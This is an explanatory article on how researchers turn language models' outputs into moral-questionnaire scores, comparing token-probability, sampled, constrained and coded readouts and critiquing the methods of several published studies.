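# Reading language models' answers to moral questionnaires: token probabilities, written answers and forced choices

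## How a model's output becomes a questionnaire score

A moral questionnaire is a list of questions about right and wrong, each with a fixed set of answers. Psychologists wrote them for people, who answer by circling a number or ticking a box. Researchers have recently given them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and published the scores as the models' moral values, foundations or beliefs.

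A language model takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time. For each piece, it first computes a probability for everything that could come next. The procedure that turns this output into a questionnaire answer, such as a "4", is called a readout. Several readouts are in use. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight on political surveys and noted that the field has not yet settled on a standard. Two researchers can therefore ask the same model the same question and report different numbers without either making a mistake.

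### The questionnaires

A common choice is the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ). It is based on moral foundations theory, according to which people's moral intuitions rest on a handful of separate concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The version that Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2008) published has two parts. In Part 1, respondents rate how relevant considerations such as "Whether or not someone suffered emotionally" are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 ("not at all relevant") to 5 ("extremely relevant"). In Part 2, they rate how much they agree with sentences such as "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn", from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Survey researchers call a question answered on an ordered scale like this a Likert item.

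The form has 32 questions, of which 30 count. The other two (whether someone was good at math, and whether it is better to do good than to do bad) are there to catch people who are not paying attention. Each foundation has six items, three from each part. On the paper form, the respondent adds up the six answers, so a foundation score runs from 0 to 30. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) uses the mean of the six instead, which keeps the score on the items' 0 to 5 scale. Someone who answers the care items with 5, 4, 4, 3, 5 and 2 has a care score of 23 on the form and 3.83 as a mean. The form lists the average scores of politically moderate Americans as 20.2 for care, 20.5 for fairness, 16.0 for loyalty, 16.5 for authority and 12.6 for purity. As means, these are 3.37, 3.42, 2.67, 2.75 and 2.10.

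A higher number raises the score on every counted MFQ item, because none are reverse-keyed (scored so that agreement counts against the trait). A respondent who habitually picks high numbers, regardless of the question, therefore scores high on all five foundations.

Other instruments also use a numbered scale but ask a different question. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) uses 116 short vignettes, including one about a girl who laughs at another student for forgetting her lines in a school play. The model rates how wrong the behaviour is, from 0 to 4.

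The two-option dilemma has no rating scale. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, built a survey of such dilemmas called MoralChoice and gave it to 28 models. Each scenario has a short description and two possible actions. In 687 of them, one action is clearly better. For example, a driver approaching a pedestrian who is crossing the street can slow down and wait or accelerate and hit the person. Another 680 have no obvious answer, such as the one in which a terminally ill mother, in constant pain, asks for help to end her life. The result is the probability that the model picks a given action. Scherrer and colleagues preferred dilemmas because they doubted that answers about abstract moral principles reflect what a model would favour in a concrete case. They also pointed out that surveys of self-reported traits assume that the respondent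 has agency, which is disputed for language models.

A forced choice requires the respondent to pick one of the listed options, with no neutral answer or abstention. A dilemma that offers only two actions is a forced choice. Part 2 of the MFQ is also one, though less obviously, because its six-point scale has no midpoint. The answers closest to indifference are "slightly disagree" and "slightly agree".

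The form of a question shapes human answers too, and survey researchers have long treated an answer as a product of both the respondent and the question. The review *Self-reports* describes how wording, format and context strongly influence what people report about their own behaviour and attitudes. The subtitle of Zaller and Feldman's *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992) contrasts answering questions with revealing preferences. Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Morality*, analysed 464,229 people's answers to the MFQ and found that a statistical model fitted them much better once it allowed for the two kinds of item, relevance and agreement. A person's answer is at least clearly the number they circled, whereas researchers who question a language model must still decide what counts as its answer.

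### Tokens, softmax and temperature

A token is the unit in which a model handles text, usually a word or part of a word. Given some text, the model's network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities: it raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are all positive and add up to 1. With u(k) for the logit of token k:

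p(k) = exp(u(k)) ÷ Σ exp(u(j)), where the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) works out the next-token distribution for the opening "So long and thanks for", with the vocabulary cut down to four words. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax converts these logits to probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

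To write, the software picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so that "the" would follow in about a third of runs. A setting called temperature, written τ, adjusts how adventurous the draw is. The software divides every logit by τ before it applies softmax:

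p(k) = exp(u(k)/τ) ÷ Σ exp(u(j)/τ)

At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same. The probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and to 0.95 at τ = 0.1, which is nearly greedy decoding. At τ = 10 the four words are almost equally probable. Raising each original probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to sum to 1 has the same effect, and it works when the logits are unavailable.

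The distribution depends on all the preceding text, including earlier questions. In *QSTN*, a software package for giving questionnaires to models, Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways of presenting the items: each in a fresh conversation, one after another in the same conversation, or all at once in a single prompt. Abdulhai and colleagues and Kirgis both used a fresh prompt for every item, so that a model's earlier answers could not influence later ones.

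### Readouts that use the probabilities

The most direct readout never lets the model write anything. In the first-token readout the researcher prints the item and its options, each with a symbol such as A or 4, and collects the distribution over the first token of the reply. Only the entries for the option symbols count. With p(k) for the probability of the symbol of option k, the simplest summary is the most likely option:

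answer = the option k for which p(k) is largest

The alternative is an average over the scale. Since the option symbols rarely hold all of the probability, the researcher first rescales (renormalises) them so that they add up to 1, and then weights each score by its share:

q(k) = p(k) ÷ Σ p(j), where the sum runs over the options only

expected score = Σ k × q(k)

In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) get the same q(k) by applying softmax to the logits of the valid symbols alone. They point out that taking the most likely option gives the same final answer for a split of 0.1 to 0.9 as for one of 0.4 to 0.6. The expected score differs between those two splits, but it is 2.5 both for a model that divides its probability evenly between 0 and 5 and for one that divides it evenly between 2 and 3.

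p(k) can be hard to obtain. Many providers return probabilities for only the most likely tokens (the top 20 for OpenAI's interface, according to Ahnert and colleagues), so an option outside that list has no reported probability. Other providers return no probabilities. Kirgis could compute a probability-weighted score only for xAI's models and for OpenAI models that do not reason before they answer. For every other model, Kirgis averaged ten queries, so the comparison between companies is also partly a comparison between these two readout methods.

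The score can also depend on which token is looked up. "A" and "A" with a space in front are different tokens, and some models put most of their probability on the version with the space. Shen and colleagues measured the mismatch rate, which is the share of questions on which two readouts, or two versions of a prompt, give different answers. They found that switching between tokens with and without the space could by itself produce a mismatch rate above 0.5, so they counted both.

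Models trained for conversation often open with a phrase before they give the option. Researchers can supply that phrase themselves by starting the reply with something like "My answer is" and taking the probabilities at the next position. For models that reason before they answer, Ahnert and colleagues take the probabilities at the first token after the reasoning ends. These probabilities depend on the reasoning in that run, so a second run may give different ones.

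A variant leaves the answer options out of the prompt. In *Large Language Models as Mirrors of Societal Moral Standards*, Papadopoulou, Mohammadi and Bagheri (2024) gave small, older models the start of a sentence about a topic in a country, such as divorce in China. They compared the log-probabilities of opposed continuations, such as "ethical" and "unethical", and averaged the difference over five pairs of words. This avoids bias toward particular option letters or digits, but the result now depends on how common each word is in such sentences, regardless of the topic.

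The second readout scores a whole answer, "4. Very relevant" for instance, where the first-token readout would use only "4". The researcher supplies each option's full text as if it were the reply and collects the probability of every token in it, given the ones before. Multiplying these gives the probability of the answer. Long answers lose out in a plain product, because each extra token brings another factor below 1. Shen and colleagues therefore use perplexity, which corrects for length. For an answer of n tokens with probabilities p1 to pn:

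perplexity = (p1 × p2 × … × pn)^(−1/n)

A low perplexity means that the model finds the text unsurprising. To get shares that add up to 1, they take the inverse and rescale:

share(k) = (1 ÷ perplexity(k)) ÷ Σ (1 ÷ perplexity(j))

When every option is a single token, this reduces to the first-token readout.

The correction for length can change which option scores higher. Suppose one option is a single token with probability 0.30, and another has three tokens with probabilities 0.20, 0.90 and 0.90. The short option has the higher plain product, 0.30 to 0.16. But the long option has the higher inverse perplexity, 0.55 to 0.30, because its second and third tokens were easy to predict after the first. Neither measure is wrong, but "the probability of the answer" is not fully defined until someone chooses between them.

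### Readouts that use the text

The quantity of interest is the probability that the model's reply, however it is worded, favours a given option. Scherrer and colleagues call this the action likelihood and define it as the sum of the probabilities of all replies that mean the same thing, such as "A", "I would slow down" and "The driver should wait". The number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can list them all. The practical approach is to sample some replies and count how many favour the option.

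This is the third readout, the sampled written answer. A written answer is the reply that the model generates, from which the researcher then extracts an option. The researcher sends the prompt N times at some temperature, and a set of rules looks through each reply for an option, so that "My answer is (A)" counts as A. If n of the N replies give option k:

share(k) = n ÷ N

The option with the most replies is then the majority vote, and the expected score is calculated from each option's share of the replies, as before. Some replies contain no valid option. Shen and colleagues count such a reply as an equal fraction of a vote for every option. This never changes which option wins, but it pulls the average score toward the middle of the scale.

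Counting uses text a user could actually receive, and it works with models whose makers publish no probabilities. But it is coarse, and a model reported as "never" choosing an unpopular action may simply have been sampled too few times. Shen and colleagues give the example of drawing five samples at temperature 0.7, a common setting, where an option with probability 0.10 has an 81% chance of never appearing. If there are only two options, temperature 0.7 raises their probabilities of 0.10 and 0.90 to the power 1/0.7, which gives 0.037 and 0.860, or 0.042 and 0.958 after rescaling. The chance that all five draws miss the rarer option is 0.958 to the fifth power, or about 0.81. The temperature accounts for part of this. At temperature 1, the chance of missing the option is 0.59 in five draws and still 0.35 in ten draws, the setting Shen and colleagues used in their own experiments.

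Restricted decoding, the fourth readout, lets the model generate only the permitted options. At each step, the software sets to zero the probability of every token that could not lead to a permitted option, rescales the remaining probabilities, and picks a token from them. Ahnert and colleagues implement this with a template in JSON, a simple machine-readable format. The reply must be a record with one field, which can hold only one of the listed answers. A longer version adds a field for free reasoning before the answer. They wanted to predict how particular people would answer political surveys, and a method that always returns a usable answer is convenient for that. It can mislead when the aim is to measure a model's own values, because a model that would otherwise have declined to answer, or said that it depends, returns one of the options instead, and the record does not show the difference.

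In free-text coding, the fifth readout, the model answers in its own words, and a person or a second model then assigns the reply to a category. In Ahnert and colleagues' version, the same model writes the reply and then classifies it, while Kreutner and colleagues' package can use a separate judge model for the classification. This readout is the closest to ordinary use, but it takes far more computing because the model writes a full reply each time, and it adds a second source of error because the coder can misread the reply. The result also depends heavily on the categories available. Ahnert and colleagues' classification step can return only the survey's own options, so unless the survey offers "don't know", a reply that takes no side is still coded as one of the survey's answers. A coder with a "no position" category would classify the same reply differently.

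These readouts sometimes differ, even for the same model and prompt. Several experiments have measured how much, mostly on opinion questions rather than moral ones.

### One invented item

As a made-up example, suppose a prompt gives a model the MFQ item about emotional suffering and asks for a digit from 0 to 5. The model's first token is "3" with probability 0.10, "4" with probability 0.30 and "5" with probability 0.25. The probabilities of "0", "1" and "2" are negligible. The remaining 0.35 goes to tokens such as "I" or "As", which would start a sentence.

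The most likely option is 4. For the expected score, the three digits together hold 0.65, so their renormalised shares are 0.15, 0.46 and 0.38, and the average is

(3 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.25) ÷ 0.65 = 2.75 ÷ 0.65 = 4.23

That looks like a clear result, a little above "very relevant". But a third of the probability belongs to replies that the first-token readout leaves out. Some of them might go on "I would say this is extremely relevant", others "As an AI, I do not make moral judgments". The first token does not tell them apart, and the score depends on what one assumes about them:

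| What happens to the remaining 0.35 | Score |
|---|---|
| Dropped, with the digits rescaled | 4.23 |
| Dropped, without rescaling | 2.75 |
| Counted as invalid and shared equally among the six options | 3.63 |
| All of it turns out to mean "somewhat relevant" (3) | 3.80 |
| All of it turns out to mean "extremely relevant" (5) | 4.50 |

Kirgis's printed formula multiplies the scores of the top three tokens by their probabilities and adds the results, without dividing by the total probability of those tokens. Applied to the three digits here, it gives 2.75, which is lower than any digit the model was likely to produce. Leaving out the division is equivalent to scoring every other reply as 0, which means "not at all wrong" on Kirgis's scale. The effect on that study may have been small, because the prompt told the models to respond with the code alone and put any comment on the next line. If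 the digits hold 0.99 of the probability, the two formulas give nearly the same score.

Using the most likely option as the score is no safer than using the average, because it also depends on what the sentences mean. If they all amount to "extremely relevant", option 5 is the most likely, at 0.60, well ahead of option 4. If they all amount to "not at all relevant", option 0 is the most likely, at 0.35, and the next option has 0.30. That second reading is far-fetched, but it is consistent with the first-token numbers.

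Of ten sampled replies, three or four would be sentences rather than numbers, and how they were handled would depend on the parsing rules. Restricted decoding from the first token would return only 3, 4 or 5, with an average of 4.23 over many runs at temperature 1, and the results would not show that the model could have replied with a sentence. The JSON template could change that average, because the model would be continuing a half-finished record, where its token probabilities might differ from those at the start of a reply. Free-text coding would record the refusals if the coding scheme had a category for them.

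The difference between 4.23 and 2.75 is large for the MFQ. If it held for all six items of a foundation, it would move that foundation's score by 1.48 points. That is more than the 1.32 points between the average moderate American's highest and lowest foundation scores, which are for fairness and purity.

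## The Moral Foundations Questionnaire: majority votes, averages and digit probabilities

Four studies of moral foundations in language models each used a different scoring method. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the now outdated GPT-3 and PaLM every MFQ item 50 times and took the most common answer. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (Aksoy, 2024) gave four models a revised questionnaire 100 times in each of eight languages and averaged the answers. Kirgis weighted ratings by their probabilities for some models and averaged ten answers for the others. *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) abandoned written answers and calculated every score from the probabilities of six digits.

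| Study | Questionnaire | What the researchers collected per item | Item score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulhai and colleagues | MFQ, 0 to 5 | 50 written answers | Majority answer |
| Aksoy | MFQ-2, 1 to 5 | 100 written answers per language | Mean |
| Kirgis | Moral Foundations Vignettes, 0 to 4 | Token probabilities (7 models) or ten written answers (14 models) | Probability-weighted sum of the top three ratings, or mean |
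| Andersen and Dichas | Norwegian MFQ, 1 to 6 | Token probabilities | Expected score over six digits |

### Votes and means

Abdulhai and colleagues asked for answers in words, such as "very relevant". Before each item they showed the model a worked example, in which the sentence "The sky is blue" was given one of the six labels. They varied that label so that it would not consistently bias the answers. They considered scoring each item by the mean answer, but chose the majority answer because a person could not give a mean as an answer. This treats the model as one respondent filling in one form. The argument is weaker at the next step, where they average six items into a foundation score and compare it with the average of a group of people.

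Abdulhai and colleagues' appendix gives standard deviations for the first ten questions, which show roughly how much variation the majority vote leaves out. DaVinci3, a version of GPT-3, gave the same answer every time on five of them. On the third, which asks about showing love for one's country, the standard deviation was 1.44. The paper does not give the counts behind that figure, but 32 answers of 5 and 18 answers of 2 would produce it. The majority answer would then be 5 and the mean 3.92. If eight of the 5s had been 2s, the majority answer would fall to 2 but the mean only to 3.44. This change would lower the model's loyalty score by half a point under the vote and by 0.08 under the mean.

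This spread may not reflect indecision. They ran GPT-3 at temperature 0, where the same prompt should return nearly the same answer, and the example's label is the only part of the prompt they describe varying. If nothing else varied, the 50 runs used only six different prompts per item, and the vote mostly measured which answer came up under the most labels. DaVinci3's answers varied almost as much (a standard deviation of 1.39) on the question about being good at math, which has no moral content. The appendix also describes collecting six answers per item, one for each example label, and averaging them. It is unclear how this fits with the 50 runs and the vote.

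Abdulhai and colleagues' main result was the distance between each model and each human group, calculated by adding up the absolute differences between their five foundation scores. DaVinci2, an earlier GPT-3 version, was closest to conservatives in a sample of anonymous internet users (1.23), slightly further from moderates (1.48) and much further from liberals (4.03). PaLM was closest to Korean conservatives (0.90), but Korean moderates were almost as close (0.93). A one-point change in the majority answer to one item moves a foundation score by 0.17, which can be enough to change which group PaLM most resembles. A change of that size would still leave DaVinci2 much further from liberals than from conservatives or moderates.

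Aksoy used the MFQ-2, which has 36 items and splits fairness into equality (the same for everyone) and proportionality (rewards that match contributions). Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"). The prompt told the models to reply only with one of the five options and prohibited apologies, disclaimers and words including "cannot", "unable" and "however". The averages therefore describe answers the models gave when they had little room to hedge or decline.

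In English, the mean care score was 4.92 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 4.90 for GPT-4o mini, 4.12 for Llama 3.1 and 3.36 for Mistral NeMo. The language of the questionnaire mattered at least as much as the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo's authority score was 4.49 in Russian and 2.43 in Spanish. The standard deviation across runs was about 0.2 in both languages, so random variation between runs cannot explain the gap. Translation might explain part of it, since "describes me fairly well" may not be equally strong in every language.

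A mean changes only slightly when a few answers change, but it can hide a split between answers, as an expected score can. Aksoy's standard deviations only partly reveal such a split, because they describe foundation scores, which average six items. If a model split evenly between 2 and 4 on every item, and its answers were independent, the standard deviation would be 1 for an item but 0.41 for the foundation.

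Averaging across languages can create the same problem. Aksoy compared the models with human answers in six languages and found no statistically significant difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and people on loyalty. Yet that model's loyalty score ranged from 2.46 in Spanish to 4.40 in Russian, so the overall agreement is weak evidence of agreement in any one language. The significant differences also need careful interpretation, because a hundred runs of one model are not equivalent to a hundred respondents, and with enough runs almost any difference becomes statistically significant.

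### The case for digit probabilities

Repeated sampling takes a lot of computation. Aksoy's design needs 28,800 answers from each model (36 items, 100 runs, eight languages). A researcher who uses digit probabilities runs the network once per item and gets the whole distribution. Andersen and Dichas needed only 32 runs for a full questionnaire, including the two attention checks.

An expected score calculated from the probabilities also has no sampling error. If the standard deviation of a model's answers to an item is 1, the mean of ten sampled answers has a standard error of 0.32, and the mean of 100 has a standard error of 0.1. The probabilities also include rare answers, which a small sample can easily miss.

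The expected score also shows small shifts. If a change of prompt raises the probability of a 4 from 0.50 to 0.60 and lowers that of a 3 from 0.50 to 0.40, the expected score rises from 3.5 to 3.6. It would take many sampled answers to detect that difference.

These advantages apply particularly to models that anyone can download and run. But researchers preserve the uncertainty only if they report the distribution, or at least its spread. They also have to account for the probability that the model gives to tokens other than the digits used in the calculation.

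### Adding up the top three ratings

Kirgis's printed formula weights the top three ratings by their probabilities but does not renormalise. If a model gives the ratings 4, 3 and 2 probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the formula gives

4 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 = 3.1

Dividing by the total probability of 0.9 gives 3.44. The formula in Kirgis's earlier slides also leaves out this division. Unless the analysis code differs from the formula, the published scores are too low by the share of the probability that lies outside the top three.

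Renormalising can still give the wrong score. If the remaining 0.1 of probability belongs to rating 1, the expected score over all five ratings is 3.2, so the printed formula is 0.1 too low and the renormalised version is 0.24 too high. Including all five ratings is better, and it is usually possible because OpenAI's interface can return probabilities for up to 20 tokens.

The error is largest where a model is least certain. For an item whose renormalised score is 3, the printed formula gives 2.97 if the top three ratings hold 0.99 of the probability, but 2.25 if the model spreads its probability more widely and those ratings hold only 0.75. Doubtful cases would therefore look less wrong than they should, while the scores of clear-cut cases would barely change.

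One of Kirgis's main findings is that the models generally rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than a sample of Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. The largest gap was on loyalty, which OpenAI's models rated particularly low. All but one of those models had probability-weighted scores, and an error that lowers uncertain ratings would also push their loyalty ratings down.

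The formula is unlikely to be the whole explanation. xAI's two Grok models were scored the same way, yet they were closer to the human baseline and rated breaches of mere social norms at least as severely as people did. Kirgis also describes a cluster of all the OpenAI models after GPT-3.5 Turbo, which would include o3-mini, a reasoning model whose scores came from ten written answers. If the formula had produced the cluster, the Grok models should have been in it and o3-mini should not.

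### When the digits hold little of the probability

Andersen and Dichas gave the Norwegian MFQ to six small open-weight models, which anyone can download. They first asked for a single number and extracted it with a pattern-matching rule. NorMistral, a model specialised in Norwegian, wrote prose instead, and Qwen2.5-1.5B mostly repeated one digit. Putting the whole questionnaire in one prompt did not help. Only Gemma 4 gave usable answers with the scale printed in either direction, and it did so for only 27 of the 32 items in one direction and 19 in the other.

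They then switched to the logits of the six tokens "1" to "6", applied softmax to those six alone, and took the expected score. They also had to end the prompt with "Svar:", Norwegian for "Answer:". Without it, NorMistral-7B almost always favoured "1", the digit with the lowest token ID in its vocabulary. Four versions of this ending gave different scores but similar rankings of the foundations. Agreement between the rankings was 0.96 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.76 for NorMistral-7B, where 1 is perfect agreement.

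Softmax over six digits always returns six shares that add up to 1, however unlikely the model was to reply with a digit. Here is an invented case in which the digits hold 4% of the probability:

| Digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.04 |
| Share after softmax over the digits | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

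The second row looks like the answer of a respondent who leans towards agreement, with an expected score of 4.50. It doesn't show that 96% of replies would begin with something other than a digit. The shares depend only on the differences between the six logits, so adding the same amount to all six changes the digits' total probability but not their shares. A model that puts 99.9% of its probability on the digits could therefore produce the same row.

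The score can look both complete and human. Andersen and Dichas add up six answers from 1 to 6, so their foundation scores run from 6 to 36 rather than the standard 0 to 30. Six items at 4.50 make 27.0, exactly the average fairness score of the 1,282 Norwegians in their comparison sample. A model with no preference among the digits would score 3.5 on each item and 21 on each foundation, close to the Norwegian averages of 21.6 for loyalty, 22.0 for authority and 20.0 for purity.

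Something similar happened in the study, where the two NorMistral models and Qwen2.5-1.5B scored close to the human average on every foundation, although the NorMistral models did not write a single digit when asked. Andersen and Dichas used the questionnaire's two attention checks to catch the problem. To pass, a respondent must answer 3 or lower on being good at math and 4 or higher on whether it is better to do good than to do bad. In the human sample, 92.2% passed. Gemma 4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B did better when the scale ran from low to high. Even when told to answer as a typical Norwegian, the other three had pass probabilities of 17% to 33%, close to the 25% that a model with no preference among the digits would get.

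The check shows whether the digit probabilities respond to the content of a question, but not whether the model would have answered with a digit. A model with only 4% of its probability on the digits could pass if that 4% were sensibly distributed. To show how likely a digit was, researchers need to report the total probability of the digits, which they can calculate from the same logits. Andersen and Dichas do not report it. They argue that the average over many runs of a model would converge on the score they calculate. This is true if the software permits only the six digits and samples at temperature 1, but not if the model replies in free prose, which contains no digits to average.

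The scores are more informative for the models that passed. Gemma 4 scored 33.0 on care and 33.3 on fairness, about six points above the Norwegian averages, and was close to the averages on the other three foundations. Qwen3-14B scored 26.7 on purity, compared with a Norwegian average of 20.0. The model scores are midpoints between two runs, one with the scale printed from low to high and one with it reversed, because the direction changed the results. Qwen3-8B passed the attention check 99% of the time with the normal scale but 30% with the reversed one, so Andersen and Dichas report only its results from the normal scale.

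The squared Mahalanobis distance measures each model's overall difference from the average Norwegian respondent, taking into account how much people vary on each foundation and how their scores on the foundations correlate. It was 3.65 for Gemma 4 and 6.26 for Qwen3-14B. Instructing the models to answer as an ordinary Norwegian survey respondent, without giving them any information about the human scores, reduced these distances to 2.05 and 2.37. The respondents' own average squared distance from their mean is about 5, which follows from the formula when there are five foundations. Even before the instruction, both models were therefore about as far from the average Norwegian as a typical Norwegian is.

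### Different readouts for different models

A comparison between models is hard to interpret if their scores come from different readouts. Take a single model that gives the ratings 4, 3, 2 and 1 probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1:

| Readout | Score |
|---|---|
| Majority of many answers | 4 |
| Top three ratings, renormalised | 3.44 |
| Mean of many answers at temperature 1 | 3.2 |
| Top three ratings, not renormalised | 3.1 |

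If four companies each sold a copy of this model and a researcher scored each copy with a different method, the companies would appear to have instilled different values. More data would not remove the differences, because they come from the scoring methods and not from chance.

Kirgis mixed two readouts because most of the interfaces left no alternative. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its programming interfaces, says that a request may return probabilities for fewer tokens than the researcher asked for. Access is worse for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, does not support token probabilities for reasoning models. It does not support the temperature setting for them either, so researchers cannot control how the answers are sampled. Users in a thread on OpenAI's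 developer forum, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, trace the restriction to o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

Some models allow a workaround. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reports getting probabilities from GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off, but not when they also required the reply to be in a fixed JSON format. That would rule out combining restricted decoding with token probabilities. The workaround may not be available at all on newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists five levels of reasoning effort, from "low" to "max", and no way to turn reasoning off.

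Researchers who want digit probabilities are therefore mostly limited to older commercial models and open-weight ones. The largest model that Andersen and Dichas tested has 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. To include the leading commercial models, researchers usually have to sample written answers from at least some of them. The choice of readout then depends on the company and the type of model, which are what the researchers want to compare.

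In Kirgis's study, differences between OpenAI or xAI and the other companies might come partly from the readout. Kirgis also found that companies' larger and more capable models were further from the human baseline than their smaller ones. A change of readout cannot have caused this trend for Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, because all their scores were averages of ten written answers. The trend is less certain for OpenAI, because o3-mini's scores came from written answers and its other models' scores came from probabilities.

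Kirgis could have avoided much of this problem by sampling ten answers per vignette from the other seven models too, since interfaces that return probabilities also return text. That would have taken 8,120 more queries, each with a very short reply, and all 21 models could then have been scored the same way. Comparing the two kinds of score for those seven models would also have shown how far the methods disagree.

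## First-token probabilities against written answers on opinion questions

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, made the comparison missing from Kirgis's study, though on opinion questions. They compared a model's first-token readout with its written answer to the same prompt, and in the worst case the two differed on about two questions in three. Their models date from 2023, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems. The cause of the disagreement is more general and has also appeared in later models.

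### One prompt, two readouts

Wang and colleagues selected 414 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. The questions ask for views on public issues, for example whether the respondent has a favourable opinion of the United Nations. They were put to six chat models: Llama 2 in three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), two versions of Mistral 7B, and the larger Mixtral 8x7B. Each model was given each question ten times, with the options in a different order each time.

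The instruction came in four versions. The "low" version told the model to select one of the listed options. "Medium" added that it should give only a single letter, and "high" added that it should start its answer with a single letter. The last version used the low wording and added a dummy question that had options called "Option 1", "Option 2" and "Option 3" and ended with "Answer: C".

For the first-token readout, Wang and colleagues took the option letter with the highest probability. Pew's answer lists include "Refused", which they kept as a lettered option, so this readout could in principle register a refusal. For the written answer, they generated a reply with greedy decoding and then identified the option given in it.

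That last step can be difficult. Some replies were simple, such as one that gave "C. Above average" after "Sure!" and a few words of preamble. In another, the model named both C and D and explained at length why it was difficult to choose. In a third, it picked "Somewhat favorable" for NATO and then added that it had no personal opinions.

One person labelled 2,070 replies by hand and a second checked the labels. Wang and colleagues trained a small language model on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest, where it agreed with the human label 99% of the time. String matching, which searched for a capital letter followed by a full stop, agreed 55% of the time. The same model without this training agreed 35% of the time, or 72% when the prompt included four worked examples.

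String matching did worst on Llama 2 7B, where it read only 25% of replies correctly, probably because so many were refusals with no option letter. A researcher who relied on it would have found a huge mismatch between first-token probabilities and written answers, most of it due to parsing error. This matters for moral surveys too, since Scherrer and colleagues also used rules to read written answers, although a careful set of rules should do better than a single pattern.

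The 99% figure is based only on labelled replies to the medium instruction, and replies to the low instruction may be wordier and harder to classify. Also, when a reply named two options, the classifier was counted as correct if it returned either one.

### How often the answers differed

In the Llama 2 family, mismatches between the first-token answer and the written answer became less common with size, falling from 66.2% for the 7B model to 13.3% for the 70B model. The Mistral models generally had lower rates. Stricter instructions reduced mismatches in five of the six models, but even an explicit request to start with a letter did not eliminate them.

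In five models, the dummy question produced more mismatches than the high instruction did. With "Answer: C" in the prompt, about 85% of Llama 2 70B's first-token choices were C, compared with 32.1% under the high instruction. The options were in random order, so a respondent choosing only by content would pick C about a fifth of the time on a five-option question. The written answers were spread more evenly. When Wang and colleagues changed the example to "Answer: A/B/C", both the first-token choices and the written answers moved towards A and B.

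Opinion questions have no answer key, so a mismatch between the two readouts does not show which one is wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore also used MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Llama 2 7B's two readouts differed on 51.4% of the questions, and the written answers were right more often, by 41.0% to 34.9%. Mistral 7B v0.1's two readouts had almost equal scores (52.0% and 51.2%) but still disagreed on 15.1% of questions. Readouts with similar overall scores can therefore give different answers to many questions, which is a problem for anyone interpreting individual items.

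### Why the letters can mislead

A chat model often opens with something other than a letter. The probability that its reply chooses option k has two parts:

P(reply chooses k) = P(it opens with the letter k and means k) + P(it opens some other way and then chooses k)

The first-token readout compares the options roughly by how often a reply opens with each option's letter. Suppose a model opens with "Sure" 97% of the time, with C 2% and with A 1%. The readout returns C, which is the more common choice among the 3% of replies that open with a letter. But if 70% of the replies that open with "Sure" go on to choose A, the overall probability of A is 0.01 + 0.97 × 0.70, or about 0.69.

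An option letter as the first token can also be misleading. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, give the example "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is just an English word. They also tested somewhat newer models on MMLU and found that the most probable first token was an option letter for 9.5% of questions with Llama 3.1 8B, 10.7% with Phi-4 and 85.9% with Qwen2 7B.

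The rate depends on the questions as well as the model. It was 69.6% on a test of social situations and 2.4% on a science test for the same Llama model, so a researcher would have to measure it on the moral questionnaire itself. Supplying the start of the reply or restricting decoding can make the model produce an answer letter where one is expected, and Ahnert and colleagues tested both.

Reading the probabilities one or two tokens later partly solves the problem. Llama 2 starts its replies with a space token, and Google's Gemma 7B usually writes "Answer:" before the letter. In the follow-up study *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) read the probabilities at the second and third token for these models. This made the results slightly more stable, but still less stable than the written answers.

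### Refusals that still received a score

Llama 2 7B refused to answer as many as 51.4% of the opinion questions, sometimes by choosing the "Refused" option and sometimes by writing that it could not give an opinion. A first-token readout can register the first kind of refusal but not the second, because "I apologize" is not one of the options. Santurkar and colleagues, who introduced this set of Pew questions in 2023, had reported few refusals.

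Refusals explain much of the mismatch but not all of it. If Llama 2 7B refused at most 51.4% of questions, and its first-token and written answers differed on 66.2%, then they must have differed for some other reason on at least 14.8% of questions.

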